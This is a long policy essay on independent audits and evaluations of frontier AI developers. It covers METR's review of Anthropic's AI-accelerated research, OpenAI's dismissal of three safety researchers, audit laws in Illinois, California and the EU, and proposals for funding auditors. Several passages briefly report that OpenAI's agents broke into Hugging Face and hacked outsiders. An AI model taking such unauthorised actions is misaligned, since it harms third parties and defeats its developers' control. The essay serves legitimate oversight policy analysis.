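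METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its main evidence was an index that combines scores on many capability tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

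These estimates are less certain than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that different methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is even less certain. Some of its evidence on productivity came from interviews and informal Slack polls, in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate, one might expect the company's models to be improving much more than twice as fast, unless something other than staff productivity was limiting progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story, also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

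METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further acceleration, but readers have to take much of this finding, one of its most consequential, on trust.

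Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish added that revealing what was driving the acceleration would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risks that worry METR. He acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive and that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

The safety argument is plausible because competitors would probably copy whatever worked. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision to redact.

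Deeper access can therefore make an evaluator's conclusion better supported but harder for anyone else to check. In May, METR could explain exactly why a survey of 16 employees did not support Anthropic's claim, and readers could judge for themselves. In November, it had much better evidence but could publish less of it. A second evaluator with the same access could check the redacted analysis without publishing it, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. For now, Anthropic has no second evaluator in its top tier. The narrower redaction rights in the October agreement may help only a little, since Anthropic considers information about compute and training too sensitive to publish.

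Anthropic let METR disagree with it in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stood against that policy.

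It is unclear whether the main finding was bad news for Anthropic. It was awkward for Dario Amodei, its chief executive, who had called in September for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might welcome faster progress. Concluding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

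### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can learn a lot from employees who feel safe talking to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR.

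Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

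OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It added that it never dismisses employees for raising concerns, that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and that it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. It gave no further details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

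The public cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers can hardly disprove a charge the company has not specified. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI chose METR as one of four evaluators.

The researchers also worried that their former colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder for outsiders to observe. If ten employees know about a weakness and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%.

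Employees could become this cautious even if OpenAI had good reason for the dismissals, because they do not know what the three did wrong. OpenAI's list of approved employees may help a little, since the people on it know they are allowed to talk, but everyone else now has more reason to keep quiet.

### Who pays the evaluators, and how much they can cover

METR still relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, but METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for the text their models process. METR therefore has no fee to lose by publishing an unwelcome finding, but it could lose its access, which donations could not replace.

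Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than most evaluators. The operational part is harder for all of them to meet because they cannot do this work unless the company gives them access, and paying them from a common fund would not change that.

Evaluators that sell their services have more to gain from a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a developer that might bid again can offer its evaluator an unusually large reward. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. If Accenture also sold Anthropic other advice, it would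 face the same conflict that Andersen did at Enron.

All these teams are small. The summer pilot at OpenAI took about six person-weeks, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 28. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about two person-years. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in larger teams with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on.

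John Strand, who owns another security company, was much more positive in the same article and hoped such access would become standard. The two views are compatible, because six people can investigate a few important questions well, but their reports are not a verdict on the whole company.

METR also has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare them. But having both agreements adds to the companies' fear, reported by CNA, that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. It also leaves the public heavily dependent on one non-profit's judgement.

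### A pilot or a retreat

The minimum for a voluntary programme is whatever the company has promised. Altman promised employee-like access. OpenAI and other companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's November announcement presents its programme as support for the accord but, as Mowshowitz notes, does not mention Altman's pledge.

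OpenAI plausibly satisfies the accord, but it has not yet kept Altman's pledge, which asks for much more. Von Arx points out that an ordinary employee can read Slack and can talk about company information with colleagues who are not on an approved list.

OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Starting this way is reasonable because giving outsiders access to source code and unreleased models creates security risks. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is an improvement on the summer pilot, whose evaluators could not disclose redactions. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI has begun, with evaluators he considers credible, though he suspects that it is backing away from the stronger promise.

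OpenAI's next steps will show which description is right. In a genuine pilot, the next evaluators would be able to talk to more employees without asking first, read internal messages and follow a problem beyond the subject agreed at the start. OpenAI could make its intentions clearer now by publishing the conditions under which it will widen access, which would also make it easier to hold the company to them. If it renews the same narrow terms after Apollo's four months and continues to cite only the accord, it will have replaced Altman's promise with an easier one. How OpenAI treats a critical evaluator will also be informative. Anthropic gave METR more access after a critical review, whereas a company that wanted only a favourable opinion would look for another evaluator.

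Anthropic's agreement with METR is harder to describe as minimum compliance, because the accord does not appear to require such deep access. In the pass-mark model described earlier, developers exceed the mark only when they have their own reasons to. Anthropic's leaders may want outside scrutiny for safety's sake, and the company also had investors and politicians to reassure. OpenAI was under even more pressure. ITPro reports that California sued it that November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. If such pressure explains the access, companies could reduce that access when public attention moves elsewhere.

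Two companies are too few to show what the industry will do, and METR's involvement in both makes them less independent as examples. The available cases probably make the industry look more open than it is, because developers that admit no evaluators produce no such reports. Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from the companies and evaluators, who all have reasons to present the arrangements favourably. A mistaken reassurance would be hard to detect, because the evidence against it may be redacted. Apollo's two reports should give the first real indication of how OpenAI uses its redaction rights when a finding is unfavourable.

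## What the new audit laws require and what they leave to the audited company

A developer can narrow a voluntary programme whenever it likes, but from 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California passed two laws in 2026 on who may audit AI, the European Union has rules on outside testing of the most powerful models, and six American technology companies signed a pledge at the White House. All of these leave the audited company a good deal of control. Even Illinois, which has the strictest audit duty, lets the company write much of the standard it must meet.

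### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

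Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased model weights. The Act does not define an unacceptable level of danger. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework.

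The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. This prevents a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still lose next year's contract for writing a critical one. The Act does not limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. It also does not define "financial interest." If free model access counted as one, the law could exclude METR, which takes no fees from developers, and accept an accounting firm that depends on those fees.

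Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The Act doesn't mention interviews or direct tests of a model, so an auditor that wants either may have to argue that it is necessary.

The Act protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to people with authority inside the company, but it does not cover reports to an outside auditor. This omission is significant because OpenAI has dismissed researchers in a dispute over their contact with outside organisations. Other whistleblower laws may still protect employees who want to help the auditor.

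Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it and send a copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The officials can request access to the report, but the Act seems to let the developer redact that version too. Lawyers could dispute that reading, because another clause implies that the state may sometimes hold an unredacted report. If the developer could redact both versions, the officials would know little more about the audit than the public does.

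A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even if the auditor always caught the violation, a $1 million fine alone would not deter a developer that saves $2 million by skipping a test. Bad publicity is probably a much stronger deterrent than the fine for a company that wants to avoid a month's delay to a major model.

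The Act gives no public body the job of checking the auditor's work, and its penalties apply to developers. An auditor that signs a false report may face a lawsuit under other laws, but there is no routine check that would expose the false report.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the Act. The companies' support suggests that neither expected the audits to burden it much, though it doesn't show that the law is weak, since a careful developer gains when its rivals have to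 be careful too.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

The final text of California's bill, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate private auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have shown that they can assess AI risks. It also states that no company has to hire one. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework".

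From 2029, the companion law bars anyone from selling or conducting audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor cannot assess its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the past year. Earlier drafts would also have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only makes the people doing the audit wait until it is over, so the hope of a well-paid job can still influence what they write.

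The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and neither law requires the company to publish it. The report must state what the auditor could not examine and where its evidence or access fell short. This would make a perfunctory audit easier to recognise if anyone outside the company saw the report. IVOs must also report each year to the state agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on their findings about each client.

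California does more than Illinois to hold auditors to account. After receiving a complaint, the agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the register. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees who report its misconduct, since they may be the only people who know that a colleague signed without opening the logs. But the agency doesn't have to repeat any audits, so it will usually depend on these reports and complaints. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

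Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, so a developer could hire an independent verification organization registered in California or choose another auditor. California does not itself require audits.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety chapter, both the developer and qualified independent evaluators should test the model. Unlike the auditors who review large platforms each year under the Digital Services Act, these evaluators don't give an opinion on each legal duty.

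A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of such a search. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few qualified evaluators are available. A strict regulator would ask whether the signatory offered enough time, access and money to attract a qualified evaluator.

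Signatories write their own safety frameworks and criteria for acceptable risk, as in Illinois. But they have to send the framework, and a report on each model, to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question whether these documents are adequate. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

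The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It could still affect the companies' behaviour if they fear public criticism for breaking it.

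| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Signatories need outside tests of their most powerful models, with exceptions | Nobody by law; six companies made a pledge |
| Against what standard? | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's own risk criteria, which the AI Office can question | The company's internal controls |
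| Who chooses and pays? | The developer; the fee cannot depend on results | The company; IVO fees cannot depend on results | The developer | Left to the company |
| What access is guaranteed? | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | None; the report must list gaps in access | Adequate access for the tests | None by law |
| Who sees the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No legal duty to publish |
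| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody routinely | A state agency or the accountancy board, usually after a complaint | The AI Office can question the evaluator's qualifications | Nobody by law |
| What follows a failed audit? | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the attorney general proves a violation | Nothing automatic | A possible fine if the developer has breached the AI Act | Nothing automatic |

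### How to pass every audit with a weaker framework

In the earlier models, a regulator set the minimum and the developer decided whether to meet it. Under a law like Illinois's, the developer makes both decisions, so it can reduce the cost of compliance by promising less.

Suppose a developer's 2028 framework says it will release a model only if skilled attackers get dangerous answers in at most 1% of attempts. Attackers succeed in 0.8% of attempts on that year's model, so the auditor reports that the company complied. On the 2029 model they succeed in 3%, and fixing the model would take three months. The company instead raises the limit to 5%, explains that it now monitors users more closely, and passes the audit again.

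In 2030 the rate of dangerous answers reaches 8%. The company replaces the limit with a promise that senior managers will judge the remaining risk acceptable before release. The managers sign a memo saying so, and the auditor confirms that the memo exists. The company passes its third audit in a row, although the rate is ten times that of the first model. Better monitoring might make up for some of this, but the audits would not show whether it did.

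Each of these reports correctly finds that the company followed its framework, so a second auditor, chosen at random and paid from a public fund, would reach the same conclusions. Illinois requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. The auditor recommends ways the company could comply better with its duties, but the Act does not require anyone to assess whether the company's limits are high enough.

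The 30-day rule might also allow a company to change its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change at the end of the month. A court might decide that the old published version still applied on the day of release, but the text does not settle the point.

Heavier penalties can make the problem worse. Suppose two developers have equally safe models. One promises to stay below 1% and has a 30% chance of missing that target. The other promises to stay below 5% and has a 2% chance of missing it. If each miss brings a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $300,000 for the stricter company and $20,000 for the other. A $100 million fine would raise these figures to $30 million and $2 million. The larger fine gives each company a stronger incentive to keep its promise, but it also encourages them to choose easier targets.

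A developer that weakens its framework too openly may lose customers, staff or political support. The publication rule makes such losses more likely, and developers cannot lawfully make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. How far a developer can weaken its framework therefore depends on whether outsiders notice the change, understand it and are willing to act.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

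No law prevented Anthropic from weakening an important commitment. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

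Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that some of the strongest protections would require help from governments or the rest of the industry. The new policy therefore separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought all developers should do.

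These reasons are serious, because a pause by one company might only transfer its customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, as in the model of an AI race where a safe developer loses to one that cuts corners. But Anthropic also stood to make money by not pausing, and every developer in a race can use the same argument. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would lose the company a lot of money, which is also when the company will most want to revise the promise.

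The revision removed a firm limit, but it also added new duties, including the regular risk reports that METR later criticised. These gave outsiders more to examine. Whether the change left the public better protected depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its old promise when doing so became expensive, which nobody can now observe.

The Illinois Act would not have stopped the change, because Anthropic published the new policy and explained it. Under the new policy, the company would no longer be breaking a promise if it continued without adequate safeguards, as long as it had no significant lead. An auditor would therefore have to judge whether Anthropic had such a lead, which requires knowledge of rivals' unreleased models.

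### What a compliance review can establish

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Homewood and colleagues, examines in detail how an outsider could check that a developer follows its own framework. Such a review can reveal that a company tested a model after its release instead of before, or that a manager approved a launch without authority. It also makes it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and quietly ignore it.

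The more precise the promise, the more a reviewer can establish.

| Promise in the framework | What a reviewer can check | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "We will run 100 hours of attack tests before release" | How many hours, when and by whom | Whether the attacks were any good |
| "We will release only if attacks succeed less than 1% of the time" | Whether the measured rate was below 1% | Whether 1% is safe enough |
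| "We will apply appropriate safeguards" | Whether someone decided that the safeguards were appropriate | Whether they were |

A reviewer can criticise the vague promise in the last row but will struggle to say that the company broke it. This would be a common problem, since developers' frameworks often leave future safeguards unspecified.

METR asked whether Anthropic's staff survey supported the company's conclusion, which is more than a compliance review has to do. If the policy had promised only a survey, Anthropic would have complied by holding one. A law could also require auditors to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, though competent auditors would disagree about that more often than about whether a survey took place.

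Homewood and colleagues describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a review, which differ in things like who conducts it, what evidence the reviewer sees and how much the public learns. The Illinois Act leaves much of this open. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety auditing, unlike financial auditing, has no settled standards. Until it does, a company that prefers the minimalist version can probably find an auditor who agrees to conduct it.

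### When an audit protects a company from lawsuits

Legislators can also encourage audits by making an audited company harder to sue. The first version of SB 813 would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

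The effect of such protection depends on what the company must prove to get it. Suppose a developer faces $10 million in expected damages from its current model, and extra safety work would halve that amount. A light audit costs $0.3 million and checks only paperwork. A demanding audit costs $1 million and confirms that the developer has done the safety work. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice when the safety work costs $3 million and when it costs $7 million.

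| Rule | Safety work costs $3 million | Safety work costs $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Does the work; total cost $8 million | Skips it; $10 million |
| Full protection after any audit | Buys the light audit and skips the work; $0.3 million | Same; $0.3 million |
| Full protection only after the demanding audit | Does the work; $4 million | Does the work; $8 million |
| Any audit cuts damages by a fifth | Buys the light audit and does the work; $7.3 million | Buys the light audit and skips the work; $8.3 million |

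If either audit gives full legal protection, both developers buy the cheaper one, and a developer that would have done the safety work without the law now skips it. If only the demanding audit gives protection, even the developer whose safety work is expensive does it, because the work and the audit together cost less than the $10 million in damages they avoid. Legal protection can therefore produce more safety than ordinary liability or much less, depending on which audits qualify.

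A small reduction in damages is a weaker incentive in either direction, and California's final clause probably offers only that. A law firm writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a company in court, for example if the company ignored a weakness described in the report. Companies might respond to that risk by fixing the weaknesses auditors find, or by asking for an audit unlikely to find any.

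The clause refers to an audit conducted "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" but does not mention the audit's result. The standards the state identifies will therefore matter more than the clause. If the state identifies several, developers will be tempted to choose the easiest.

The audits in the final law seem less demanding than those in earlier versions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one earlier version included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which the final text omits. Another draft covered audits of whether a system met minimum safety and security requirements. The final version covers audits of the internal controls needed for legal compliance, but a company can have excellent controls and still have a dangerous model. However, the state must also consider whether an IVO can assess a model's risks, so it can still set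 tougher standards.

### Why let companies write their own frameworks?

Legislators could have written specific tests and limits into law, but these would have aged quickly. For example, if a statute had required the autonomy tests that Anthropic's models have outgrown, every developer would have had to keep running them until the legislature amended it. The Illinois Act itself contains a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it will not cover equally dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

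Developers also know more than legislators about how their models fail, and different models may need different safeguards. A developer can fit its framework to its own models and change it as soon as it learns something new. Illinois requires each company to review its framework at least once a year, and from 2029 the state's emergency management agency will report each year on any changes it recommends to the law.

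Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare companies. Researchers have already graded twelve frameworks against one another, and reporters noticed Anthropic's change at once. A company with an unusually weak framework may have to explain itself to customers and politicians. A framework also becomes more than public relations once a state can fine the company for ignoring it.

However, comparing frameworks shows only which is strongest, and all of them may be too weak. The argument that rules go out of date is a persuasive reason not to write technical tests into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to let a regulator reject an inadequate framework or update a minimum standard each year. The AI Office can already question frameworks under the European code, although it is not yet clear how often it will insist on changes.

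### California considers a minimum set by the state

On 18 September 2026, nine days after the two California laws were approved, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The order requires the state to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The laws' ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

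The order also asked experts to consider stronger rules, including stationing auditors inside frontier companies and having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Another proposal was a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous models, but the order did not immediately require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

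Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. The most important one for audits is that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would also have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment. The developer in the example could still rewrite its framework in 2029, but it would fail the audit if its new limit fell below the state's minimum.

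The experts also want the state to license auditors and to be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They suggest that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies so that the companies will continue to work with them.

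The experts also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. A percentage surcharge would give developers another reason to prefer less thorough audits, because they would pay more on a $1 million audit than on a $300,000 one. A flat charge on each developer would avoid this.

The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model that its developer will not contain. That would be a far stronger threat than a $1 million fine, but officials would probably use it as rarely as Gujarat's board closed plants, so California would also need smaller penalties for ordinary violations. The recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the companies will have a chance to influence the minimum requirements before they become law.

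## Proposals to change who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

The experts who advised California want the state to license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. Other researchers propose paying auditors from a common fund, involving insurers, or having government staff run the most sensitive tests. Governments have hardly tried these ideas on frontier AI companies, so the support for them comes mostly from economic reasoning and experience in other industries.

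### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

One proposal would divide AI regulation between government and private regulators. Its proponents argue that legislatures cannot write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that industry standards bodies have no democratic mandate to make choices about fairness or acceptable risk. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would find ways to achieve it. One might write rules for carmakers, while another might build software that scans driving data for dangerous behaviour. Each company would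 choose its regulator and could switch.

The scheme would give private regulators a reason to invent cheaper ways of checking, because lower prices would win them clients. Hadfield and Clark say these firms would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any firm that failed to achieve the required outcome.

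Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a voluntary version built on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which California's new law lets the state designate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes developers opting in and getting "legal clarity" in return. Scholl points out that this version drops the private regulator's power to penalise its clients. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

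Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that IVOs could "insulate the facts" about AI from the political choices that follow. After AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outsiders, he and Hadfield wrote in Fortune (2026) that the public still has no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety from one with mediocre practices. They noted that aircraft and drug makers do not have the final say on their own products. This comparison is a good argument for outside checks but a weaker one for competition between the checkers, because an aircraft maker that dislikes the American regulator's decision cannot hire a rival regulator.

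Scholl's main objection is that developers will pay for speed and a low price, so a verifier that does more than the government's minimum will lose business. Customers may not object, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl notes that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods.

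Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this, so the threat's effectiveness depends heavily on how quickly the government notices a lax verifier. Suppose leniency brings in an extra $5 million a year, the licence is worth $50 million in future profits, and the verifier discounts future money at 10% a year. If the government is certain to discover the leniency but takes ten years, the extra business is worth about $31 million today and the lost licence only about $19 million. The verifier therefore profits from being lenient, but it would lose money if the government took seven years or less.

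A government could probably spot a lax regulator of self-driving cars within months from the accident figures. But if a verifier wrongly decided that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, the mistake might not become visible for years. Hadfield and Clark suggest that in such cases a panel of experts judge whether the verifier's methods justify "high confidence" that the model is safe. The panel would need much of the technical knowledge that governments lack.

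They accept that governments would still have to hire technical staff and pay for supervision. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as failures where supervision was poor or absent. The 737 MAX crashes followed repeated official warnings about weak oversight.

Frontier AI also has too few companies for the scheme to work as intended. In an industry with 1,000 AI companies, the government might supervise only five or ten private regulators, which would save it much work. With five developers and five private regulators, it would save no work, and a typical regulator would depend on a single client. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. Their proposal looks much better suited to self-driving cars or software used in hiring.

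The argument for this scheme is mostly by analogy. The closest formal support is the model of vigilant incentives, in which the government takes back an auditor's fee if the auditor misses a problem. This works only if the government discovers what the auditor missed.

### A common fund that picks the auditor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier companies pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund, instead of the company being assessed, would choose and pay each assessor. An assessor could then write a critical report without risking its next contract with the company.

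They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million for the largest companies. Even $10 million could pay for several audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, according to their rough cost estimates. The contribution depends on how much the company invests, so a shallower audit would not reduce it. California's proposed surcharge on audit fees would let a company save money by having a shallower audit.

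The plan also includes rotating assessors after a set period, giving them a protected way to report interference, and penalising companies that retaliate. However, Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to start the fund. If contributions were voluntary and five companies each paid a fifth, one angry company could cut the budget by 20%. The fund's managers, instead of the assessor, would then be under pressure to please the companies. A compulsory levy would prevent this because companies couldn't choose to stop paying.

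A fund also can't guarantee access. METR, for example, depends on developers' permission. The levy would have to come with a law that gives the fund's assessors a right of access.

The Gujarat trial offers some support for paying auditors from a fund, since it assigned auditors at random and paid them from a pool. But it tested these changes together with back-checks and pay for accuracy, so it does not show that a fund alone would achieve much. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend any payment model for AI.

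The fund might address Scholl's worry about losing competition by planting known flaws in some audits and giving more of the next year's work to the assessors that found the most. Assessors would then compete to find problems instead of to please developers. But some subjects may have only one qualified assessor, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time in organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety.

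### Insurers with their own money at stake

Fire insurers did much to develop product testing in the United States. In 1893 the engineer William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair, and the next year he opened a testing laboratory with insurers' backing. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark appears on many household appliances. The insurers wanted accurate tests because they would have to pay claims for fire damage.

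Manufacturers later paid for most of the testing themselves, so the laboratory depended on fees from the companies whose products it tested. But insurers also relied on its mark and would have lost money if the mark had become meaningless. AI audits paid for by developers can therefore work better when a well-informed reader of the report stands to lose from its mistakes.

Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, have a similar origin. Koivula and Tlaie recount that more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. TÜV Rheinland, which later certified PIP's breast implants, is a less encouraging example from the same tradition.

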